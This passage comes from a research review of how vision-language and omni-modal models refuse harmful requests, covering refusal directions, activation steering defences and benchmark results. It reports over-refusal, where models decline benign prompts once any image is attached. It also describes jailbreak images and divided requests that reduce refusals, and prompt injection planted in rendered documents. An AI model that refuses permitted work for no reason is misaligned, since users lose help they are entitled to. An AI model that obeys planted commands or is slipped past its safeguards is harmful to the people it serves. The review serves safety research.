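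The last two columns matter most here because the text is neutral and asks the model to act on the image. Under this query, the ten models refused 10.4 to 93.4 percent of harmful pictures and 61.7 to 100 percent of rendered text. Every model refused rendered text more often than pictures, with a gap of 6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 51 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Most of these models therefore refuse often enough for an experimenter to test what causes the refusals, as Li and colleagues later do by ablating neurons.

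Part of that gap comes from how the team chose the intents. They kept an intent only if nearly all the models refused it as text, so the refusal rates for plain text (79.2 to 99.6 percent) are high by construction. This selection also raises the rates for rendered text, which contains the same words the models had already refused. The team did not require models to refuse the pictures. The set leaves out more than half of the 992 intents, including any on which the models disagreed widely, so these rates apply to clear-cut requests.

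When the text itself is harmful, the image affects refusals much less. Five of the ten models refused more than 90 percent of the direct requests under every image condition. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, adding the harmful picture lowered refusals from 90.7 to 76.9 percent, and in about half of the changed cases the model referred to the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6 percent of the direct requests with no image and 95.6 percent with a harmful picture, but a blank canvas raised refusals to the same 95.6 percent.

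### What the text asks for

A content moderator or a blind user might need a description of a photograph of a pipe bomb. If the text below the photograph asks how to store fresh basil, refusing is a mistake. A low refusal rate on either kind of request is therefore not necessarily a safety failure, and may be desirable.

*DUAL-Bench* takes this view of its description task. It classes refusals as over-refusal even when the written instruction in the image is harmful, and gives the example of a user who wants to help someone whose image expresses thoughts of self-harm. It prefers a "safe completion", which describes the harmless parts of the image and warns about the rest. Of the 18 VLMs tested, GPT-5-Nano did this most often, but for only 12.9 percent of the harmful images.

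The 18 models' refusal rates on images of harmful instructions ranged from 2.8 percent for GPT-5 to 70.4 percent for GPT-4.1. On matching images of benign instructions, 17 of the 18 refused less than 2 percent of the time, so the harmful wording accounts for nearly all of these refusals. The gap between these two OpenAI models probably comes more from policy than from perception, since both can read plain type.

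Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It refused 20.9 percent of the harmful written instructions when asked to describe them, 32.1 percent when asked an unrelated question, and 78.8 percent when asked to list the steps. The gap between the first two figures may be due to the studies' different images and judges. The last two figures are more directly comparable because they come from the same images in VISAFE-EVAL.

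This problem also affects tests of a refusal direction. A model has little reason to refuse to describe a picture of a bomb, so if the component along the direction barely rises, that doesn't show that pictures are unable to raise it. The same caution applies to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, which counts refusals to caption safe and unsafe pictures.

### Refusals that come from attaching an image

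The unrelated questions in VISAFE-EVAL also show that much of a refusal rate can come from the mere presence of an image. On average, the ten models refused 2.6 percent of these questions with no image, 13.9 percent with an ordinary photograph, and 18.0 percent with a harmful picture. Adding an ordinary photograph therefore raised the refusal rate almost three-quarters as much as adding a harmful picture did.

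The models differ a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.4 percent of the questions with an ordinary photograph and 18.6 percent with a harmful picture, a difference of about one question. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more with ordinary photographs. In Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful pictures raised refusals to 24.8 percent, from 8.8 percent with ordinary photographs. Some of the refusals with ordinary photographs may be complaints that the photograph doesn't match the question, which a judge could easily count as declining to answer.

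Zhang and colleagues used a blank canvas to isolate the effect of an image's presence. The canvas made Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals jump on borderline prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. On 100 everyday instructions, the model refused 2 percent with or without the canvas. The canvas therefore lowered the level of apparent risk at which the model refuses.

The canvas made LLaVA-1.5-7B less safe, as it did Pixtral-12B. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 37 percent of harmful requests without an image and to 76 percent with the canvas. Of the 100 prompts, 39 changed from a safe reply to a harmful one, and none changed the other way.

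Zhang and colleagues ruled out input length as the reason that adding an image increases refusals. An image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens, so they padded the text of borderline prompts with filler to match. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54 percent of these prompts both with no padding and with the longest padding, but 86 percent with a canvas that took up about as many tokens as the longest padding. Telling the model to ignore the image reduced refusals only a little. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 10 percent of the borderline prompts with no image, 64 percent with the canvas, and 52 percent with the canvas and an instruction to ignore it.

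A blank canvas is also not a sufficient control for every image. When the researchers replaced it with a same-sized image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the borderline prompts rose by 28 points. The rate rose by 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1 point for GPT-4o mini. Harmless writing in an image can therefore raise refusals in some models, so a study of harmful writing should compare it with harmless writing. *DUAL-Bench* makes this comparison, but VISAFE-EVAL does not.

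Li and colleagues report refusal rates for the neutral query only with harmful pictures and with rendered text. Without a safe-image baseline, we don't know how often their models refuse to list the steps of the activity in an ordinary photograph. A reply such as "there is no clear activity here" could also be counted as a refusal. The 62.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B may therefore include a fair number of refusals unrelated to harm. Such refusals are unlikely to make up much of the 93.4 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, since a model that declined most ordinary photographs would be close to useless.

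### Written words or a stated request

With the neutral query, all ten models refused rendered text more often than pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to "textual leakage". In their view, the model recovers the words from the image, and those words trigger the safety mechanism that the backbone learned from text. A picture triggers it only to the extent that it conveys similar information. The results for InternVL3.5-8B fit this explanation well. It refused 92.3 percent of the requests as plain text, 89.2 percent when they were rendered as images alongside the neutral query, and 57.8 percent when pictures replaced the rendered text.

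However, the two kinds of image also differ in how directly they convey a request. An image that reads "How do I make a pipe bomb?" states the request. Given a photograph of a man at a workbench, the model has to identify the object, work out what the man is doing and infer that the user wants to do the same. Many harmful intents are also hard to photograph. A picture of someone committing tax fraud is likely to show a person at a desk with papers, and a model that responds with steps for doing paperwork has made no safety error. Pictures would therefore draw fewer refusals even if a clearly recognized harm in a picture triggered refusal as reliably as the word for it.

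Some evidence favours this second explanation. Qwen3.5-9B refused every rendered request when the text asked for the steps, but only 10.6 percent when the text asked an unrelated question, which is less than the 17.5 percent it refused with pictures. The rendered words were equally legible in both cases, but the user's text required the model to act on them only in the first.

Models can also mistake writing in an image for the user's instruction. *DUAL-Bench* describes a case in which GPT-4.1 was asked to describe an image of a harmless written instruction but followed the instruction instead. Llama 4 Scout gave direct answers to only 87 percent of the benign images, mainly because of this confusion. If the written instruction is harmful, a model that mistakes it for the user's request will refuse it as it would refuse the same request in text, but this confusion can't occur when the image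 contains no writing.

Nor does naming the hazard always lead to a refusal. In a pilot experiment for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 98.3 percent of replies were safe when the text contained the harmful cues and 53.3 percent when only the image did. The researchers then read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B to image-and-text requests whose text was benign. In 37 percent, the model seemed to overlook the risk. It gave one user tips for getting a message across in a high-pressure situation without mentioning that the woman in the picture was holding a gun. In the other 63 percent, it responded to the risky element but didn't treat it as a risk. Asked how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item", it correctly called the item a firearm and gave advice on swapping them. The model had recovered the relevant word and written it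 down, and it still complied. (The 37 percent is less certain, because a model can register a gun without mentioning it.)

A comparison within VISAFE-EVAL points the same way, though weakly. The thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 50.8 percent of the harmful pictures under the neutral query, against 93.4 percent for the standard version. The other thinking model in the study, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, had the lowest rate of all. Both Qwen versions refused nearly all of the rendered text. If models failed to refuse because they hadn't put the picture into words, reasoning in writing before answering should have raised refusals by giving them a chance to do so. Two models are too few to support a general claim, and the extra reasoning may have led them to harmless interpretations of ambiguous pictures.

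Replacing images with written captions tests the idea more directly, but the results conflict. Two earlier studies, ECSO and VLSBench, reported that models are safer with captions than with images, as Li and colleagues' reading would predict. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a study of safety in daily life, captions did not improve safety in InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and improved it only marginally in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The paper's explanation is that many of its hazards lie in small visual details that captions tend to leave out. This is plausible, so the result is only weak evidence about captions that do name the hazard.

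VISAFE-EVAL could separate the two explanations by adding an image condition with a rendered description of the scene, such as "A man is assembling a pipe bomb", in place of a rendered request. The description would put the scene into words but, like the picture, contain no request. If models asked to list the steps refused the description about as often as the rendered request, the words alone would probably be enough to explain the difference between the rendered request and the picture. If they refused it only as often as the picture, the wording of the request would matter more. The comparison would need pictures that the model can correctly name and a harmless rendered sentence as a baseline.

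## Does harmful text rendered as an image activate the text refusal direction?

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, harmful text rendered as an image activates the text refusal direction almost as strongly as the same words typed into the prompt. The activation is much weaker when the request is split between text and image. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) traces both effects through the model's layers.

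Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is an omni-modal model, meaning it accepts audio and video as well as text and images. It is built like a VLM with extra encoders, so researchers can measure a text-derived direction in it the same way.

### The same request in eleven forms

Wang and colleagues built the AdvBench-Omni test set by turning each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 11 versions. Four versions contain the whole request in a single modality: text, an image of black words on a white background, synthetic speech, or a video that shows the words with a blank second before and after. The other seven split the request across two or three of these modalities.

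To divide a request, GPT-5 replaced its specific content with a reference to the image. A harmless request for a story about a brave knight becomes "Tell me a story about the character in the image," and the image contains the words "a brave knight". For harmful requests, the remaining text has to look harmless by itself, which makes the divided requests similar to VISAFE-EVAL's "list the steps" prompts with rendered text. The team also made all 11 versions of 500 harmless requests, bringing the total to 11,220 prompts.

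The point of rendering the words, rather than illustrating them, is to change the modality without changing the meaning. Wang and colleagues justify this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(S; h(Y)) ≤ I(S; Y)

Here S is the meaning of the request, Y is the input, h(Y) is the model's internal representation of it, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The model can't represent more of the meaning than the input contains. If a picture leaves out part of a request, the refusal rate may be low only because that part is missing. Rendered text leaves out almost nothing, but a model that reads images badly could still lose much of it, since the inequality only sets an upper limit.

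As a check, the team compared the model's activations for each version with its activations for plain text. When the whole request was in a single modality, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.85 through most layers. The team also had an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, draw a picture for each request. For these pictures, the similarity fell from about 0.7 to about 0.6 in layers 15 to 27.

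That gap is a good reason to prefer rendered words for a controlled experiment, but it is little evidence about refusal, because it is measured on the whole activation, most of which has nothing to do with refusing. A picture's activation could differ greatly from the text's overall and still have a large component along the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues report that component only for AdvBench-Omni, so their results on the refusal direction apply to written and spoken words, not to pictures.

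### How strongly rendered words register

At each layer, the team computed a text refusal vector v, the difference in means between harmful and harmless text. They then scored every input x by

p(x) = (h(x) − h̄_safe)·v / ‖v‖²

where h̄_safe is the mean activation on harmless text. A score of 0 means that the input sits level with the average harmless text along v, and a score of 1 means that it sits level with the average harmful text. In the toy model from the start of the report, where v = (3, 4, 0), the harmful prompt (5, 5, 2) scores 1.4 and the harmless prompt (1, 0, 2) scores 0.12. Because the score is relative to the length of v, layers with large activations and layers with small ones share a scale.

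After layer 16, harmful requests presented entirely as an image, speech or video all scored above 0.9. This result alone could be misleading. The zero point comes from harmless text, so the score includes any shift that images cause regardless of their content.

To avoid this problem, the team also computed a separate refusal vector for each modality. For rendered text, this is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The subtraction cancels any shift that all rendered images share. The table compares these vectors with the text vector. Its last column multiplies the cosine by the length ratio to give the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along v, on the same scale as p.

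| Form of the request | Cosine with text vector | Length relative to text vector | Separation along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.89 |
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.98 |
| Video of the words | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.76 |
| Divided between text and another modality | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

For rendered images, the separation of 0.89 between harmful and harmless text is nearly as large as the harmful images' score. If the two measurements come from similar layers, harmless rendered images score close to 0, and the harmful ones score high mostly because of the meaning of the text.

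It's less clear that the shared component is about safety. AdvBench requests differ from everyday instructions in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm, and a rendered request contains the same words as the typed one. A model that reads images well would reproduce all of these differences, so the cosine of 0.941 might largely reflect how well the model reads. One could test this by computing the difference vector between two harmless subjects, such as cooking and finance, once from text and once from images. If those two vectors also had a cosine of about 0.94, the high similarity would not be specific to harm. Even then, the later layers would receive nearly the same vector from the image as from the text, which text-trained refusals would need to work on images.

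The model's behaviour fits the measurements. It refused more than 90 percent of whole requests in each modality, in line with the high refusal rates for rendered text in VISAFE-EVAL. The judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe without access to the request, so a harmless answer to a misread request also counted as a refusal.

Other omni-modal models look much less safe with images. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three on *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which converts the same seed requests into different modalities. Attacks using its image prompts succeeded 82 to 86 percent of the time. Differences in the models and image prompts probably explain much of the contrast.

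The two studies also use different refusal directions. Guo and colleagues subtract the mean activation on harmful text the model answered from the mean on harmful text it refused, which holds harmfulness fixed. They found that this direction still broadly separated refused from answered requests in other modalities, but the two groups overlapped more as inputs moved further from text. Wang and colleagues derive theirs by comparing harmful with harmless requests. A direction can separate harmful images from harmless ones well and still predict poorly which harmful images the model will refuse.

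### Why divided requests register less

When Wang and colleagues divided requests between modalities, refusal rates fell to about 75 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and about 50 percent in MiniCPM-o-2.6. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the scores of these requests rose through the early layers to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7. The team calls this "Mid-layer Dissolution".

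The score can fall even while the refusal signal grows, because it is relative to text at the same layer. The curve therefore doesn't require that the model builds a signal and then loses it, as the name suggests. Suppose that between two layers the separation for text grows from 10 units to 20, while the component for a divided request grows from 9.5 to 12. The score then falls from 0.95 to 0.60. In that case, the layers after 12 would be amplifying the signal much more for typed requests than for divided ones.

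Part of the final 0.7 may also be unrelated to harm. Harmful divided requests score only 0.33 to 0.62 higher than harmless ones. If that gap holds at the same layers as the 0.7, harmless divided requests score about 0.1 to 0.4 rather than 0.

The weaker separation has two possible sources. The difference between harmful and harmless requests might point in another direction, or it might point the same way but be shorter. Since the separation is the cosine times the length ratio, taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

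log(separation) = log(cosine) + log(length ratio)

From a decomposition of this kind, Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3 percent of the variance to length and 9.8 percent to direction.

That figure exaggerates the role of length, because a variance squares each contribution. The lowest cosine and length ratio in the table are 0.73 and 0.45, and their logarithms are −0.31 and −0.80. Length therefore accounts for 72 percent of the drop in that case, but after squaring its share appears to be 87 percent. The paper's appendix also gives a different formula, which adds the variance of the activations' lengths to the variance of their cosines. These quantities are on different scales, so the one with larger numbers would dominate the sum whatever caused the drop. The ranges in the table are better evidence. For any cosine and length ratio within them, length accounts for at least half of the drop.

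So the harmful and harmless averages move closer together, mostly along the line that separates them in text. Every divided request may produce a weaker signal, or most may produce a full signal and the rest none. If 79 percent of requests scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, the average would also be about 0.7. A plot of individual scores, with refused and answered requests marked, would distinguish the two cases.

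It's also doubtful that the image causes the weakening. A whole request in an image registers almost fully, and requests split between text and speech show a similar loss. In both weakened cases, the model has to put the request together from two pieces. A text-only control with the removed words on a separate line would settle this, but it is missing. If the score fell there too, the split would be responsible and the modality would matter little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a request might confuse the model. They reply that real attackers would split requests anyway, which is a good reason to test such prompts but doesn't identify the cause. They also suggest comparing split prompts with ones in which every modality contains the complete request.

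### A shared refusal vector

The refusal vectors for different modalities are similar, so the team looked for a component they share. They first ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on seven of the vectors. Four came from whole requests and three from requests split between text and one other modality. The first component explained about 80 percent of the variation and separated the long vectors of whole requests from the short vectors of split requests. The second component separated text and speech from image and video.

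They then stacked the vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. Its first singular vector is the direction u, of length one, that maximises

(u·v₁)² + (u·v₂)² + … + (u·vₘ)²

where v₁ to vₘ are the refusal vectors for the different modalities. This is the single direction that best fits all of them together. Wang and colleagues call it the "golden refusal vector" and argue that it represents refusal without the traces of any one modality. Because the sum squares each term, long vectors count for more than short ones. The vectors for whole requests are the longest and lie close to the text vector, so the shared vector can't be far from it either.

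The team added the shared vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at layers 15 to 17 while the model processed divided requests. They tested whether the vector would make the model refuse more harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The table gives averages over requests divided between text and image, text and speech, and text and video.

| Vector added | Strength α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
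|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| Text | 0.02 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared | 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Text | 0.05 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Shared | 0.05 | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| Text | 0.1 | 99.9% | 38.8% |
| Shared | 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the highest strength, where the model answered 46.2 percent of harmless requests with the shared vector and 38.8 percent with the text vector. But refusals of harmful requests were near 100 percent at that strength, so a slightly weaker text vector might have done just as well. At α = 0.05, the two vectors produced the same refusal rate, and the shared vector's advantage on harmless requests shrank to about 2 points. The plain text vector's own performance is more interesting. At α = 0.02, it raised refusals of requests divided between text and image from 78.9 to 91.9 percent, while the model still answered 88.8 percent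 of harmless requests.

Adding αv at a layer raises the score p there by exactly α, so three additions of 0.02 raise it by roughly 0.06 in total if v is similar across the three layers. Since this small change stopped more than half of the harmful answers, many of the requests that the model had answered were probably already close to being refused. This suggests that the signal is weaker in most divided requests rather than missing in a few. However, the experiment had no random control, and the judge would also have labelled the output "safe" if the change had disrupted the model and made it write harmless nonsense.

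*SARSteer*, a study of audio-language models, reports that text-style steering fails on audio because audio and text activations lie too far apart. This seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.974 for speech in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The models may differ, but the cosine also can't measure this gap, because subtracting the activations for harmless speech from those for harmful speech removes everything that all speech has in common.

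A fixed steering strength is too much for some inputs and too little for others, so Wang and colleagues built a defence called OmniSteer that chooses the strength for each input. At every steered layer, a small neural network takes the current activation and outputs a number α, and the model adds α times the shared vector to the activation. Training pushes the activation's component along the shared vector above one threshold for harmful inputs and keeps it below another for harmless ones.

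Across three omni-modal models and eight test sets, OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9 to 91.2 percent. A competing method that adds safety reminders around the prompt reached 85.2 percent. Accuracy on OmniBench, a general test of omni-modal understanding, changed by about 2 points or less. The gains were uneven, and MiniCPM-o-2.6's refusal rate fell from 58.4 to 54.9 percent on harmful prompts that combine text, video and audio.

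OmniSteer isn't a clean test of whether text safety training carries over to images. It uses a vector to steer the model towards refusal, but the small networks that set the steering strength for each input were trained to recognise harm from labelled examples that included images, speech and video. On HoliSafe, a test set of image and text combinations, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with the full method refused 85.3 percent of harmful inputs and answered 98.5 percent of harmless ones. With a fixed strength in place of the networks, it refused 84.6 percent of harmful inputs but answered only 63.2 percent of harmless ones. Replacing the shared vector with the text vector made little difference, with 82.5 percent of harmful inputs refused and 98.8 percent of harmless ones answered.

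Wang and colleagues call this comparison an "ablation study" in the engineering sense of swapping out parts of a method. They don't remove the refusal direction from a model that is refusing a rendered request, so their experiments cover only response and addition. The response result is strong for whole rendered requests, and the addition result applies to divided ones. Their experiments don't test whether the model refuses a rendered request because of its component along v. The layer-by-layer measurements come only from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although MiniCPM-o-2.6 had more trouble with divided requests.

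### Legibility

The paper doesn't give the font size or resolution of its images, and both could affect the results. If the model misses some of the words, the score along v falls, which looks the same as a safety signal that transfers badly. The refusal rate could rise, because the judge counts a harmless answer to a misread request as safe.

Such failures may have occurred with the harmless requests. Without steering, the model answered 98.3 percent of those divided between text and speech but only 88.8 percent of those divided between text and image. The judge for harmless requests counted replies such as "I can't see the image" as refusals, so some of the difference may come from words that the model didn't read or didn't look for. The model can't have had serious trouble reading requests shown entirely as images, though, because their scores were close to those of text requests.

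In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much rendering settings can matter for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in a document that a model is reading for someone else. One of their commands was to replace the model's answer with a fixed phrase. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed the rendered command by more than 25 percentage points. Widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels had an effect of similar size. Their pages were long documents, and a single sentence on a white background is probably less sensitive to these settings. Still, a gap of a few points between text and image could easily depend on the renderer.

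Even when a model can read words in an image, they can affect it less than the same words given as text. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to transcribe two kinds of rendered command, it copied more than half of them correctly, but it carried out none when answering the user's question. Qwen3-VL-8B executed 1.1 percent of the same kinds of command from page images and 41.8 percent from a machine-read text transcript of those pages, despite the transcript's errors. Ignoring a planted command is the right behaviour, so these are not safety failures, and refusal may work differently. The results still show that a transcription test would help exclude unread images but wouldn't guarantee that a model treats rendered words as it treats typed ones.

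The same team found that the vision encoder spreads a rendered command across the page's image tokens before the backbone receives them. When they stopped all other positions from attending to the tokens of a typed command, Qwen3-VL-8B no longer carried it out. Blocking attention to the image tokens that covered a rendered command reduced execution of one command only from 53.1 to 46.9 percent, and only blocking the whole page brought it to zero. If harmful words spread in the same way, removing a refusal direction only at the tokens where the words appear could leave most of the signal in place.

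Rendered commands were also easier to disrupt. In several conditions, random changes to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations, matched in size to the targeted changes, stopped it from following a command in an image. This random control would therefore be especially important in a removal test on rendered requests.

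## How does attaching an image shift the model relative to the refusal direction?

In the open models tested so far, attaching almost any image moves activations partly away from refusal, and reversing that shift restores some refusals. Most of the evidence comes from harmful text with an image attached, so it better explains why a model stops refusing a typed request than why it answers a neutral question about a harmful picture.

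### Moving activations back towards text

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that because developers train the vision and language parts of a VLM separately, an input with an image produces activations in a region that the backbone's safety training never covered.

The main test used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious text requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model doesn't need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9 percent of the requests without an image and 61.5 percent with one. The rate was nearly as high with blank images (56.9 percent) and images covered in noise (57.2 percent), but only 5.5 percent when a written caption replaced each image. Most of the increase therefore came from the presence of an image, not from its content.

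To reverse the effect, they built a method called CMRM, which estimates what the activation would be if the image contributed only its content:

h* = h(text, image) + α[h(text) − h(text, meaningless image)]

The term in brackets is the image offset with its sign reversed. Liu and colleagues computed it either separately for each prompt or as one vector per layer shared across prompts, taken from the main direction of variation in the dataset. Correcting the last token at every layer with the shared vectors cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe replies from 61.5 to 5.4 percent, and the prompt-specific version cut it to 3.2 percent. Both versions lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, by about 2 points.

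Meaningless test images are an easy test of the prompt-by-prompt version. If both images are blank, the second and fourth terms of the formula cancel at α = 1, leaving h(text), the activation of a prompt that the model already refuses. The results with ordinary photographs are therefore more informative. The judge also treated any safe reply as a refusal, so garbled replies might have counted as successes.

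A later test found much weaker results for CMRM. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful requests from the HADES test set, paired with generated pictures. Attack success (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) fell only from 77.3 to 73.8 percent, while ScienceQA accuracy dropped from 64.0 to 45.2 percent. CMRM did better on other models and test sets. Differences in implementation may partly explain the weaker results, because the original CMRM paper adds the text-minus-image vector in one formula and subtracts it in another. Subtracting it would push the activation further from text.

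### The part of the shift along the refusal direction

CMRM's vector comes from comparing inputs with and without an image and doesn't use refusals, so its success doesn't show how the offset relates to the refusal direction. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) made that connection in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, arguing that an image makes a harmful input look safer to the model than it is. Their method is called ShiftDC. According to Guo and colleagues, it runs the model on the input with the image and on a text-only counterpart, then cancels the difference between the two runs only along the text refusal direction. This is the copying test described earlier, with the text run as the source. Guo and colleagues' own method, ReGap, instead cancels only the part of the offset perpendicular to the refusal direction.

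The toy model from the start of the report shows the difference. Its refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a harmful text prompt gave the activation (5, 5, 2), which has a component of 7 along r̂. Suppose attaching an image adds (−3, −4, 12). The activation becomes (2, 1, 14), and its component along r̂ falls to 2.

| Correction | Activation afterwards | Component along r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 14) | 2 |
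| Cancel the whole offset (CMRM) | (5, 5, 2) | 7 |
| Cancel only the part along r̂ (ShiftDC) | (5, 5, 14) | 7 |
| Cancel only the perpendicular part (ReGap) | (2, 1, 2) | 2 |

If the model stops refusing because it loses this component, ShiftDC should work as well as CMRM. ReGap could work only if the perpendicular part interferes with later layers.

Guo and colleagues tested ShiftDC on image prompts from *Omni-SafetyBench*. Attack success fell from 82.1 to 53.0 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 86.4 to 70.7 percent in MiniCPM-o-4.5, and from 83.8 to 54.1 percent in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Restoring the text-derived component therefore seems to bring back some refusals, but most of the attacks still work. The test had no random control. ShiftDC also sometimes damaged the model. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on an audio test fell from 66.0 to 3.2 percent, although its score on a visual test stayed the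 same.

When a harmful picture comes with neutral text, the effect of ShiftDC depends heavily on the text-only counterpart. If the counterpart were just the neutral text, ShiftDC would set the component to a harmless value and erase any signal the picture had produced. Guo and colleagues used synthesized captions to build the counterparts where necessary. The correction can then cancel the image offset, but it can also supply information about harm that the model never extracted from the picture. A drop in attack success could come from either effect or both.

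### Fifteen combinations of model and layer

Yin and colleagues isolated the offset more carefully by holding the text fixed. They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, each at an early, a middle and a late layer, which makes 15 combinations. They ran each prompt with no image, with a benign image and with a jailbreak image, and measured the shift that each image caused:

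Δ_B = h(text, benign image) − h(text)

Δ_J = h(text, jailbreak image) − h(text)

In all 15 combinations, every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. The average benign and jailbreak shifts also pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 (0.949 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B). Much of an image's effect on these activations is therefore the same whether or not the image is an attack.

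Yin and colleagues' own classifiers suggest that most of the information separating jailbreak images from benign ones lies off this shared line, although the researchers argue that the images differ mainly in how far they push along it. Position along the line distinguished the two kinds of image only weakly, with an average AUC of 0.66 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 0.99, and removing the shared direction barely affected them. However, the model may not use the information off the line to decide whether to refuse.

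To test whether the shared shift causes the loss of refusals, the team subtracted it at one layer:

h′ = h − α‖Δ_B‖ û

Here û is the average benign shift scaled to length one, ‖Δ_B‖ is the length of the shift for the prompt in question, and α is normally 1. û was estimated on half of the prompts and tested on the rest. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 10 of 63 prompts with jailbreak images (0.159). Subtracting the shift raised this to 39 (0.619), while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 10.

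The next table gives the gain in refusals over the random control, in percentage points.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4.6 | 26.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 26.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 | 52.1 | 81.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 27.7 | 77.1 | 70.2 |

The gain was reliably above zero in 13 of the 15 combinations, all except the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Eleven still passed after a strict correction for running 15 tests. These figures use phrase scoring, and the gains were much smaller when a language model judged the replies.

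The size of the effect is uncertain for another reason. In a second run at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the shift raised the refusal rate only to 0.349. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to including the prompts used to estimate û, but testing a method on its own calibration data would normally make it look better. A third test, on 40 prompts, gave 0.325. The random control rules out general disruption as the cause of the gain, but the reported gain of 46 points may be too high.

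The third test also varied α. Refusals rose from 0.100 with no subtraction to 0.325 at α = 1, 0.575 at α = 1.5 and 0.725 at α = 2. The team describes a plateau between 1 and 1.5, but refusals kept rising. Strong subtraction probably does more than cancel the image's effect and also acts as a refusal vector in its own right. At this layer, jailbreak images moved activations by 20.1 units on average, with a cosine of 0.62 to û, or about 12.5 units along û. Suppose a benign image causes a shift 16 units long. Subtracting that length once moves the activation 3.5 units past its text-only position along û, and subtracting it twice moves it 19.5 units past. If subtraction only cancelled the image's effect, we wouldn't expect refusals to keep rising once the activation had passed its text-only position.

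### Which way the text vector points

The same study computed a vector from text alone, as the difference between average activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. This vector's cosine with the average benign-image shift was positive in all 15 combinations (mean 0.35, range 0.17 to 0.65).

Yin and colleagues call their text vector a "refusal direction" but give no formula that shows its sign. Most refusal directions are the refused average minus the answered average, so subtracting one should make a model refuse less. Subtracting this vector made the models refuse more, so it must point from refusal towards compliance. Their explanation of the overlap fits this, since it describes both the text vector and the image shift as running from refusal to compliance. Under the convention used in the rest of this report, the image shift has a mean cosine of about −0.35 with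 the text-derived refusal direction. The made-up offset in the toy model has a similar cosine, −0.38.

The average shift has a cosine of −0.35 with the text-derived refusal direction, so its component opposite that direction is about a third of its length. Most of the shift is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

Subtracting the text vector raised refusals by an average of 0.171 across the 15 combinations, compared with 0.219 for the image shift. A random vector lowered them by 0.010. These averages come from the second run, and results varied widely between combinations. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the image shift raised refusals from 0.159 to 0.349, while subtracting the text vector had no effect. At the middle layer of Pixtral-12B, the two gave similar refusal rates, 0.771 and 0.792. The text vector did better than the image shift in four combinations, worse in nine and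 equally well in two. The team scaled both vectors to the length of the image shift, so the text vector was much larger than the part of the image shift that lies along the text direction. The gain of 0.171 therefore shows that a large change along the text direction restores refusals, but not that the image removed them by moving the model the opposite way.

The comparison has two further problems. The team labels the text vector "CMRM-like", but the image shift is closer to CMRM, which subtracts an image's general effect and doesn't compare refused with answered prompts. The tables of accuracy on image questions also give the same scores for the text vector and the image shift in all 15 combinations, on both the Chinese and the English test. Two vectors with a cosine of at most 0.65 are very unlikely to match on all 30 scores, so the text vector's side effects are best treated as unknown.

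### Whether the harmful request was in the text

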